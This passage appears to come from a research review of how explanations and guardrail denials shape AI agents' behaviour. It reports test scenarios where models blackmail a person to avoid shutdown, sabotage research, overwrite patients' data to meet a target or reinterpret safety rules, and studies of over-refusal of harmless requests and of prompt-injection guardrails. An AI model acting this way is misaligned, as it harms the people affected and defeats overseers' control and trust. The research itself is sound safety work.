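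Explanations also helped agents learn to experiment. In one version of the task, only one feature determined the reward in each episode, and the agent had three practice rounds to find out which. It could use a "magic wand" to change an object's colour, shape or texture, then see whether picking the object that now stood out earned a reward. In the final round it had no wand, and a correct choice earned ten times as much as in practice. Only agents trained with explanations learned to experiment this way. An agent could not safely test its guesses like this if a test could cause a real catastrophe.

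Explanations helped much less when they described objects in the room without regard to what the agent had just done, and irrelevant sentences didn't help at all. Giving the agent explanations to read without training it to predict them didn't help either, probably because an agent can easily ignore an input. These agents had to learn the language from scratch, through many repetitions, and nothing in their world was dangerous.

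### Right actions, with and without deliberation

A large language model starts with much more knowledge. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining, and then fine-tune it on examples of good responses. They measure training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic used fine-tuning to correct its Claude models' misbehavior in fictional tests where a model could reach its goals by doing harm. In one test, the model is an agent with access to company emails. It learns that the person about to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In the other tests, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

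The researchers first trained the model on situations much like the tests. They generated about 10,000 transcripts and kept only those in which the model resisted the temptation. Although every example showed the right action, misconduct fell only to 15%.

The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions. In the most effective version, they instructed the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training, so the model learned only from the situations and the responses. After this training, misconduct fell to about 3%.

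In both sets of transcripts, a model refuses to misbehave, but the responses in the second set explain why more thoroughly. In one of these responses, the model reasons that altering performance data would be falsification. It also decides that the measure used to judge it is unfair and that it should object openly through proper channels. The researchers got similar results when they cut every set to 8,000 transcripts. The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of reasons, because the extra instructions may have improved the model's conduct as well as its explanations.

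### Advising someone else

The most efficient training set consisted of conversations in which the user, not the model, could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model gave advice.

In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks about a rule requiring staff to approve any automatic defence that affects more than 10% of the network. The rule followed an incident in which an automatic response cut off 47,000 customers, but attackers now exploit the delay while staff decide. Claude declines to name a new threshold. It asks why the earlier response went wrong and whether anyone has fixed the cause, because if not, a higher threshold would only allow a bigger accident.

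| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misconduct on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar temptations, right action only | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar temptations, with deliberation | About 29 million | About 3% |
| Similar temptations, with deliberation, larger set | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on advice about dilemmas did little to reduce misconduct unless the advice was of high quality. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely lower than with no training.

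In a broader automated assessment of behaviour, training on situations like the tests did not reduce misconduct, while the advice-trained model did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such situations, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The larger set of temptations apparently included deliberation too, so good reasons may not carry over well if every example involves the same kind of situation. Training close to the test also makes the test less useful, because the score improves while the model still misbehaves in other situations.

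The effect of the advice set generalised to a very different task, acting alone with access to email. This was still not a test of far transfer as defined earlier, because the researchers generated the dilemmas by first describing the behaviour that worried them, an AI taking extreme action to advance its own interests. The conversations looked nothing like the tests but targeted the same fault. Even a 1% rate would be too high if the harm were a catastrophe, although few real situations offer so strong a temptation.

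### Documents that explain the rules

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that in unfamiliar situations the model defaulted to behavior learned from pretraining text about AI, including science fiction. In one sabotage test, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They therefore trained models on documents discussing the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The stories described the characters' reasons as well as their actions and did not focus on blackmail.

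With a large, well-constructed set of documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers don't know what made the stories work and think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have been enough.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether such documents change what a model learns from examples. They trained two copies of a small language model on different documents about its supposed values. One set attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured affordable options in art, transport and fashion, and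 the second took more pro-American positions on politics. As in the odd-one-out game, the examples were identical, and what the model learned from them depended on the stated reason.

They also tried the method on two larger models in a test where an agent learns that it may be replaced and could do harm to prevent it. Misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in one and from 54% to 7% in the other. Training on examples with written reasoning but no documents left it at 48% and 14%. Training on the documents alone was also much less effective than combining the two. But with far more examples, one of the models did about as well without the documents, provided the examples included reasoning.

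In their most useful comparison, the researchers wrote three guides for a model around the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second explained the values behind them, and the third, as long as the second, broke them down into many detailed subrules. The researchers also matched the amount of training text. Both longer guides led to less misconduct than the rules alone, so more detailed rules can provide some of the benefit of giving reasons.

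Explanations did better than bare rules or subrules at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify harm. In the first model, this happened 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In the second, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. Explaining a rule's purpose may make it harder for a model to twist the wording.

### When the documents stop working

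OpenAI had less success with this kind of training. In March 2026, its *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported the results of training a model on 230,000 documents in which a fictional AI behaves well and rejects a harmful alternative for stated reasons. The model was then trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety examples. It did better than an ordinary model on questions similar to the documents, but on more realistic tasks for agents it did no better than an ordinary model or one trained on stories of AIs behaving badly. This fits the finding by Li, Wichers and colleagues that documents work best alongside examples of good behaviour.

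In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that a few contrary examples could undo the effect. Their model assigned crews to trading ships in an invented world. They first trained it on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter, a set of rules for sharing out work fairly. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest, so the examples fitted either motive. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher put profit first, the rate fell to 13%.

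They also left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the examples, though the documents still covered them. The documents raised compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. These gains may understate what reasons can do, because the charter is largely a procedure for ranking crews, and nobody could work out from a general idea of fairness that a tie goes to the crew with more deferrals that quarter. The effect of the 2% is harder to discount, since it concerned the model's motive rather than its memory of a clause.

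Training can also produce broad improvements without stated reasons. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios, and its behaviour also improved in areas the training did not cover.

### Judging by wording or by outcome

A language model trained only on verdicts may learn which words tend to come before a refusal. It might then refuse to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program, but help with a real bank robbery if the user describes it as part of a video game.

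Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, built a test of 600 requests that combine alarming or innocent wording with a harmful or harmless likely outcome. None of the twelve models they tested handled the mismatched cases well. One of Meta's Llama models answered only 18% of harmful requests in innocent wording, but refused 65% of harmless ones in alarming wording. One of Google's Gemma models more often made the opposite mistake, answering 69% of those harmful requests and refusing 18% of the harmless ones.

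They then fine-tuned the model Qwen2.5-7B separately on three sets of examples. The first contained only final answers, including refusals. The second added reasoning about safety, and the third added reasoning about what would happen if the model complied. The last column below is the average of the two error rates.

| Training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Average error |
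|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6% | 26.0% | 43.3% |
| Answers only | 14.8% | 68.8% | 41.8% |
| Reasoning about safety | 19.5% | 55.0% | 37.3% |
| Reasoning about consequences | 16.7% | 53.2% | 35.0% |

Training on answers alone made the model refuse more requests of every kind but barely improved its ability to tell harmful ones from harmless ones. Adding reasoning about consequences improved that ability, and a second model showed the same pattern. But both models still refused about half of the harmless requests. Training on answers alone also protected better against some attempts to trick the models into helping.

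Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, trained a model to refuse harmful requests with a short apology. It handled plain requests well but often complied when a request was disguised in an unfamiliar way, such as a question about how people did something in the past. When the researchers sampled up to 128 responses to each request, they were much more likely to get at least one safe response. They concluded that the model already had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it reliably.

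This evidence is weaker than it may appear, because a model that randomly refused 5% of requests would have a 99.9% chance of refusing at least once in 128 attempts. More convincingly, training the model to reason through each request before answering made it significantly better at resisting unfamiliar tricks.

Reasoning only partly solves the problem. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), two safety-trained reasoning models refused every harmful request stated outright, but refused less reliably when they had to infer the harmful aim from fragments.

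### What these comparisons leave out

The researchers trained these language models on finished examples of good behaviour, or on documents about it, rather than by blocking bad actions. The plain transcripts in *Teaching Claude Why* show the right action but no attempt at the wrong one and no veto, like a record of the ledge that contains only "go round". The fall from 15% to 3% therefore measures the effect of adding deliberation to a good example. Adding it to a veto may have a larger or smaller effect. Giving a working agent a reason at the moment of denial is different again, because the agent can read it without further training.

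Before fine-tuning, models such as Claude had also been trained on text about blackmail, its victims and its legal consequences, so a few million tokens of advice could draw on that knowledge. A robot that has never seen anything fall has no such knowledge, so the words "you would fall" would mean little to it until it had connected them to something it could perceive or predict.

### Reciting a reason and acting on it

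A model trained on reasons might learn to produce them without learning to act on them. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that models from 2023 to early 2025 recognised the danger more than 98% of the time when asked about a risky action in general terms, such as deleting files without checking them. When placed in the same situations as agents, they acted safely in fewer than 26% of cases. The researchers had picked situations in which agents had already behaved dangerously, so the second figure understates how often such agents acted safely overall.

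The knowledge was still useful in a filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted safely 18% of the time by itself and 80% of the time when another instance of the same model, working from a general description of the situation, criticised each proposed action.

The gap persists in some newer models. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on tasks in which breaking a rule would help them meet a target. One task was to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. One model decided without evidence that the other 25 patients' test results were "data entry errors" and overwrote them. Violation rates ranged from 0% to 62.8%. When asked later, models often judged their own actions unethical.

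Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs. Anthropic has used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on every model it has released since Opus 4.5. The result is consistent with those methods working, but it doesn't show that they were the cause, because Claude differs from the other models in many other ways.

Thinking before acting also doesn't reliably make models follow the values they endorse. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) compared the values that four models endorsed with the values in their advice on everyday dilemmas. Writing out their reasoning first made three of the four models slightly less consistent.

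The clearest case of recitation comes from Baines and colleagues. One of their two charter-trained models followed the charter 90% of the time and the other 13%, but both gave much the same answers in conversation. Those answers showed knowledge of the clauses and stated a preference for following rules over making a profit. In another experiment, a model often reasoned about the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

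Kutasov and colleagues considered the same risk. Their models that recalled the constitution best also tended to behave better in the blackmail test, which suggests they had learned more than its wording. But the models described their own beliefs differently from "Claude's" beliefs, so they had not fully adopted the character in the documents.

Training can make a model's descriptions of its behaviour match what it does more closely. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked a model to state how it handled a type of request, then rewarded it for following its own rule. Its failure rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 15.0% to 0.5%, with little increase in refusals of harmless ones. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), a model learned to explain its answers to one set of questions while also learning to answer a second set, which was nonsense. It could then explain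 its answers to the nonsense questions without having practised explaining them. Its accuracy was 90.5% on the nonsense questions it had trained on and 79.8% on new ones. However, an accurate description of a habit doesn't show that the stated reason caused it.

A stronger test is to change the fact that the reason depends on. If a model refuses to delete files because there is no backup, it should agree to delete them once a backup exists. Wu, Quan and colleagues did something similar by writing requests that change the likely outcome separately from the wording. They also found that a simple classifier applied to the models' middle layers could identify harmful outcomes almost perfectly, even when the wording was misleading. The models' answers often didn't reflect that information.

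## How language-model agents respond when a tool call is denied

A language-model agent acts through tools, which are programs that can, for example, look up an order, send a refund or delete a file. The model writes a call to a tool, other software runs it, and the model reads the result as text before its next step. A filter, which researchers usually call a guardrail, can check the call before the tool runs. If the guardrail denies the call, the tool doesn't run and the model gets a message instead of a result.

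A denied tool call leaves a more accurate record than many reinforcement learning filters do. In the earlier ledge example, the data either made "cut" look harmless or left it out. When a tool call is denied, the model's context (the text it works from) normally contains both the call it proposed and the fact that the call didn't run. The denial message can also include a reason.

After a tool call is denied, the model can change course while the denial is still in its context. But its weights stay the same, so it may make the same call again in its next task. A lasting change needs either further training or a stored note that the software adds to later contexts. Testing for lasting learning requires observing later tasks, but most studies of denied tool calls measure only how the model adjusts while the denial is in its context.

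### A denial with and without an explanation

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, compared agents that received a bare denial with agents that also received an explanation. Their guardrail checks each call against rules written in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Some rules concern the present, such as whether an order belongs to the customer. Others concern the past, such as whether the agent looked up a reservation before changing it. The guardrail allows a call only if all of these conditions hold:

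allow = (at least one permit applies) and (every requirement is met) and (no prohibition applies) and (no check fails to run)

The guardrail denies a call when evidence is missing. The agent also can't satisfy a rule by saying that the customer has agreed, because the guardrail looks for a separate record of approval for that exact call. Sankar and colleagues proved that the guardrail's decisions match the formal meaning of the rules, so no forbidden call can run as long as the guardrail has accurate information and checks every call that matters. The proof doesn't show that the rules themselves are right.

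Suppose an agent tries to exchange a customer's purchase without asking the customer to confirm. If the denial is bare, the agent learns only that the call didn't run. A fuller denial also names the rule the call broke and adds a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange".

Five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, attempted 278 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company. Each model attempted each task once without the guardrail, once with denials that gave no reason and once with denials that included an explanation.

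| Measure, all five models | No guardrail | Bare denial | Denial with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | None | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions denied | None | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions later carried out with the requirement met | None | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

After 30% of denials without an explanation, the agent's next attempt at the action was the same call, which the guardrail denied again. With an explanation, this fell to 22%. One possible reason is that an unexplained denial looks like a temporary fault, so retrying is sensible. The model can't tell whether the network failed or the customer hasn't agreed.

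The effect is clearest in the 2-billion-parameter model. It made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions when denials came without explanations, compared with 144 calls for 104 actions when they came with explanations. For the smallest model, explanations didn't change the share of denials followed by an identical call, and it recovered only five actions either way.

Nearly two-thirds of the overall drop in blocked calls came from fewer repeats, and the rest came from agents attempting fewer different forbidden actions. An agent told to get confirmation for one exchange may have remembered to ask before the next. But the models' outputs and the simulated customers varied from run to run, so some of this difference could be chance.

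The rise in completed tasks from 68.9% to 70.9% was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but the rise in recoveries was (p = 0.02). Explanations raised task completion for four of the five models, by 2.2 to 5.8 percentage points. The largest model's completion rate fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. It completed 43 tasks only in the run where denials came without explanations. In 35 of those tasks, it received no denials in the run with explanations, so the explanations couldn't have caused those failures.

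Many of the denied actions should never have gone ahead, so a recovery rate of 9.1% is not as poor as it sounds. The guardrail's rules produced 1,613 denials across the two versions. In 344 of them, the right response was to make no call, because the action was already done or the policy ruled it out. Another 534 needed a different tool, mostly because agents for the phone company had tried to operate the customer's own device.

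When agents recovered, they usually finished the task, in 26 of 34 cases after bare denials and 35 of 48 after denials with explanations. When they were denied and didn't recover, they finished only about 35% of the time, with or without an explanation. Explanations therefore seem to have helped by making agents recover more often, not by making them more likely to finish once they had recovered.

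An explanation also doesn't help if the agent has no permitted way to complete the task. On a second set of tasks, the researchers gave agents permission to read records but not to change them. Even with explanations, agents completed none of the legitimate travel and finance tasks, compared with 67% of travel tasks and 87% of finance tasks without the guardrail.

The hints in this experiment gave the missing step without explaining what harm it prevents. A model could follow "Ask the customer to confirm" and complete the exchange without having learned why unapproved exchanges are bad. Models of this kind were probably trained on plenty of text about unauthorised payments, so they may supply the reason themselves, but the experiment didn't test this.

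Sankar and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't require the agent to learn. Lean searches for a small edit to the denied call, such as changing a refund to go to the original payment method, and proves that the rules allow the edited call. It found an edit for 88 of the 252 denials caused by wrong details in the call, typically in 2 milliseconds. This resembles replacement in reinforcement learning, except that the edit must preserve what the user wanted. The researchers ran the search only on recorded denials, so no agent received a repaired call.

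### Turning a denial into a new plan

Denying a whole task can be the wrong response when only part of it is dangerous. For example, an agent doing legitimate work might read a web page or file that contains a malicious instruction. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a guardrail called Tri-Guard to give one of three verdicts. "Proceed" lets the call run, "refuse" ends the task, and "update" tells the agent to revise its plan. With each verdict, Tri-Guard writes a short analysis of what the user wanted, where the agent's reasoning went wrong and what risk the call carries.

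Four agents were tested on tasks that contained a malicious instruction. With Tri-Guard, they carried out that instruction in 10% of cases on average, down from 74% without a guardrail. They completed the user's own task in 69% of cases, up from 28%.

Feedback alone wasn't enough to produce this result. When the researchers used the same language model as the guardrail without the extra training, agents followed the malicious instruction about 5% of the time but completed 26% of the users' tasks. The untrained guardrail tended to order a refusal when a revision would have worked.

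*ToolSafe* (2026), an earlier design, also sends feedback to the agent, but Sun and colleagues describe its message as a generic hint to try safer tools. When the malicious instruction was in a tool's output, Qwen3-32B completed 16% of users' tasks under *ToolSafe* and 62% under Tri-Guard. The two systems also use different guardrail models, so more specific advice may explain only part of the gap.

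After an "update" verdict, one more revision led to "proceed" or "refuse" in 93.4% of cases, while 2.5% used up all the permitted attempts. But in the published algorithm, the feedback goes into a temporary copy of the agent's context. Once Tri-Guard approves a plan, only that plan and its result enter the permanent history. The agent starts its next step with no record of the mistake, so the feedback helps it fix the current step but leaves it little to learn from, even within the same task.

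Sun and colleagues didn't test Tri-Guard with its explanations removed. Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, came closer to isolating the effect of plan revision in a test of their own company's product. Four models each faced 400 situations in which they might make an unsafe call. They made an unsafe call in 10.6% of runs without a guardrail, 7.7% when the guardrail checked calls first, and 7.1% when it also helped them revise their plans. The last two figures are about 123 and 114 unsafe runs out of 1,600, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.614). Task completion was about 71% with either version of the guardrail.

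Explanations made a clearer difference when the same company's system checked written answers. When models retried without being told why an answer was rejected, 49.1% of the rejected answers eventually passed, compared with 60.3% when they received the reasons. Feedback may be easier to use when rewriting an answer than when replanning a task, because the model has the faulty text to correct. Of the 169 answers that never passed, feedback made 21 worse.

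### When the guardrail misses the danger

Two benchmarks published in 2026 let agents retry after feedback, but neither included denials without feedback. They therefore measure how well a guardrail and its feedback work together, but not how much each contributes.

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests a guardrail that looks for missing details, skipped steps and pointless calls. It sends back a correction such as "Missing required parameter user_id" and allows two retries before it blocks the call and alerts a person. Without the guardrail, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 of 580 scenarios. The guardrail turned 30 of those failures into successes and only two of the 429 successes into failures. Most of the errors were ordinary mistakes in using tools, though, and correcting those doesn't show that an agent recognises danger.

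*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) set up 45 computer tasks, each with a harmless instruction and an easy way to cause damage. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser, and the agent should leave the other history alone. A guardrail briefly explained each denial and allowed two retries.

Without it, the agent finished 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With it, the agent finished 28 safely and 15 unsafely, and ran out of retries on the other two. Only one unsafe run became a safe success, and one run that had been safe ended early.

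Detection was probably the bottleneck. The guardrail classified 80% of actions correctly across the whole benchmark but only 50% of those from these harder tasks. When the guardrail misses a harmful action, the agent receives no explanation to learn from. If the guardrail approves the deletion of the whole history, the agent's context will even contain evidence that the deletion was acceptable.

### Does anything last beyond the task?

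The closest thing to lasting learning in this work happens outside the agent. In *SafeCoEvo*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran an agent through 1,024 tasks in order. After each task, their system drew general lessons from what had happened and stored them as instructions, memories, procedures and permission rules for later tasks. It also retrained the guardrail on the first 512 tasks, but the language model doing the tasks never changed.

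| System | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions and guardrail | 28.4% | 43.8% |
| Stored lessons, fixed guardrail | 18.0% | 75.2% |
| Stored lessons, retrained guardrail | 14.0% | 76.1% |

Most of the improvement came from the stored lessons. Some of them go into the agent's instructions, so the agent may have proposed better actions, in addition to having more of its bad ones caught. The jump in completed tasks suggests it did, though looser permission rules could also have contributed. The lessons were based on the benchmark's evaluation after each task, which provides more information than a denial.

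Cheng and colleagues also set aside tasks from four scenarios that the agent hadn't encountered. They tested the whole system on these tasks, including the guardrail, so even a good result wouldn't show what the agent could do alone.

*AIR* (2026) stores its lessons as new rules for the guardrail. Over three rounds of the same 100 tasks, incidents caused by a coding agent fell from 54 to 6 and then to 0, by which point the guardrail had nine rules. Because each round used the same tasks, this is weak evidence that the rules would prevent incidents on new ones. The rules work by blocking harmful plans, so an agent could carry out such plans again if the guardrail were removed.

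Other researchers do train the agent. For example, Cheng and colleagues' method, SafeEvolve, updates the agent together with its safety instructions. But a limited search up to early December 2026 found no study that trained a language-model agent on records of its own denials, then tested it on a new kind of hazard or without a guardrail, as in the filter-off tests in Snake and the driving simulator. Training on reasons has changed how models behave, but those models learned from finished examples and documents, not from denials.

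Researchers could use existing records to train three copies of a model: one on unexplained denials from the shop and airline tasks, one on the same denials with explanations, and one on ordinary transcripts. They could then run all three on the simulated phone-company tasks with the guardrail recording violations but not blocking them. Sankar and colleagues did something similar when they replayed their unguarded runs through the Lean rules and found at least 33 forbidden calls that had taken effect.

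Those 33 calls came from 28 of 1,390 runs, or 2%. Researchers would need about 2,300 runs for each copy of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1%. They would also need tasks with different kinds of harm, since an agent that has learned to ask for confirmation in a shop could do well at a phone company just by doing the same.
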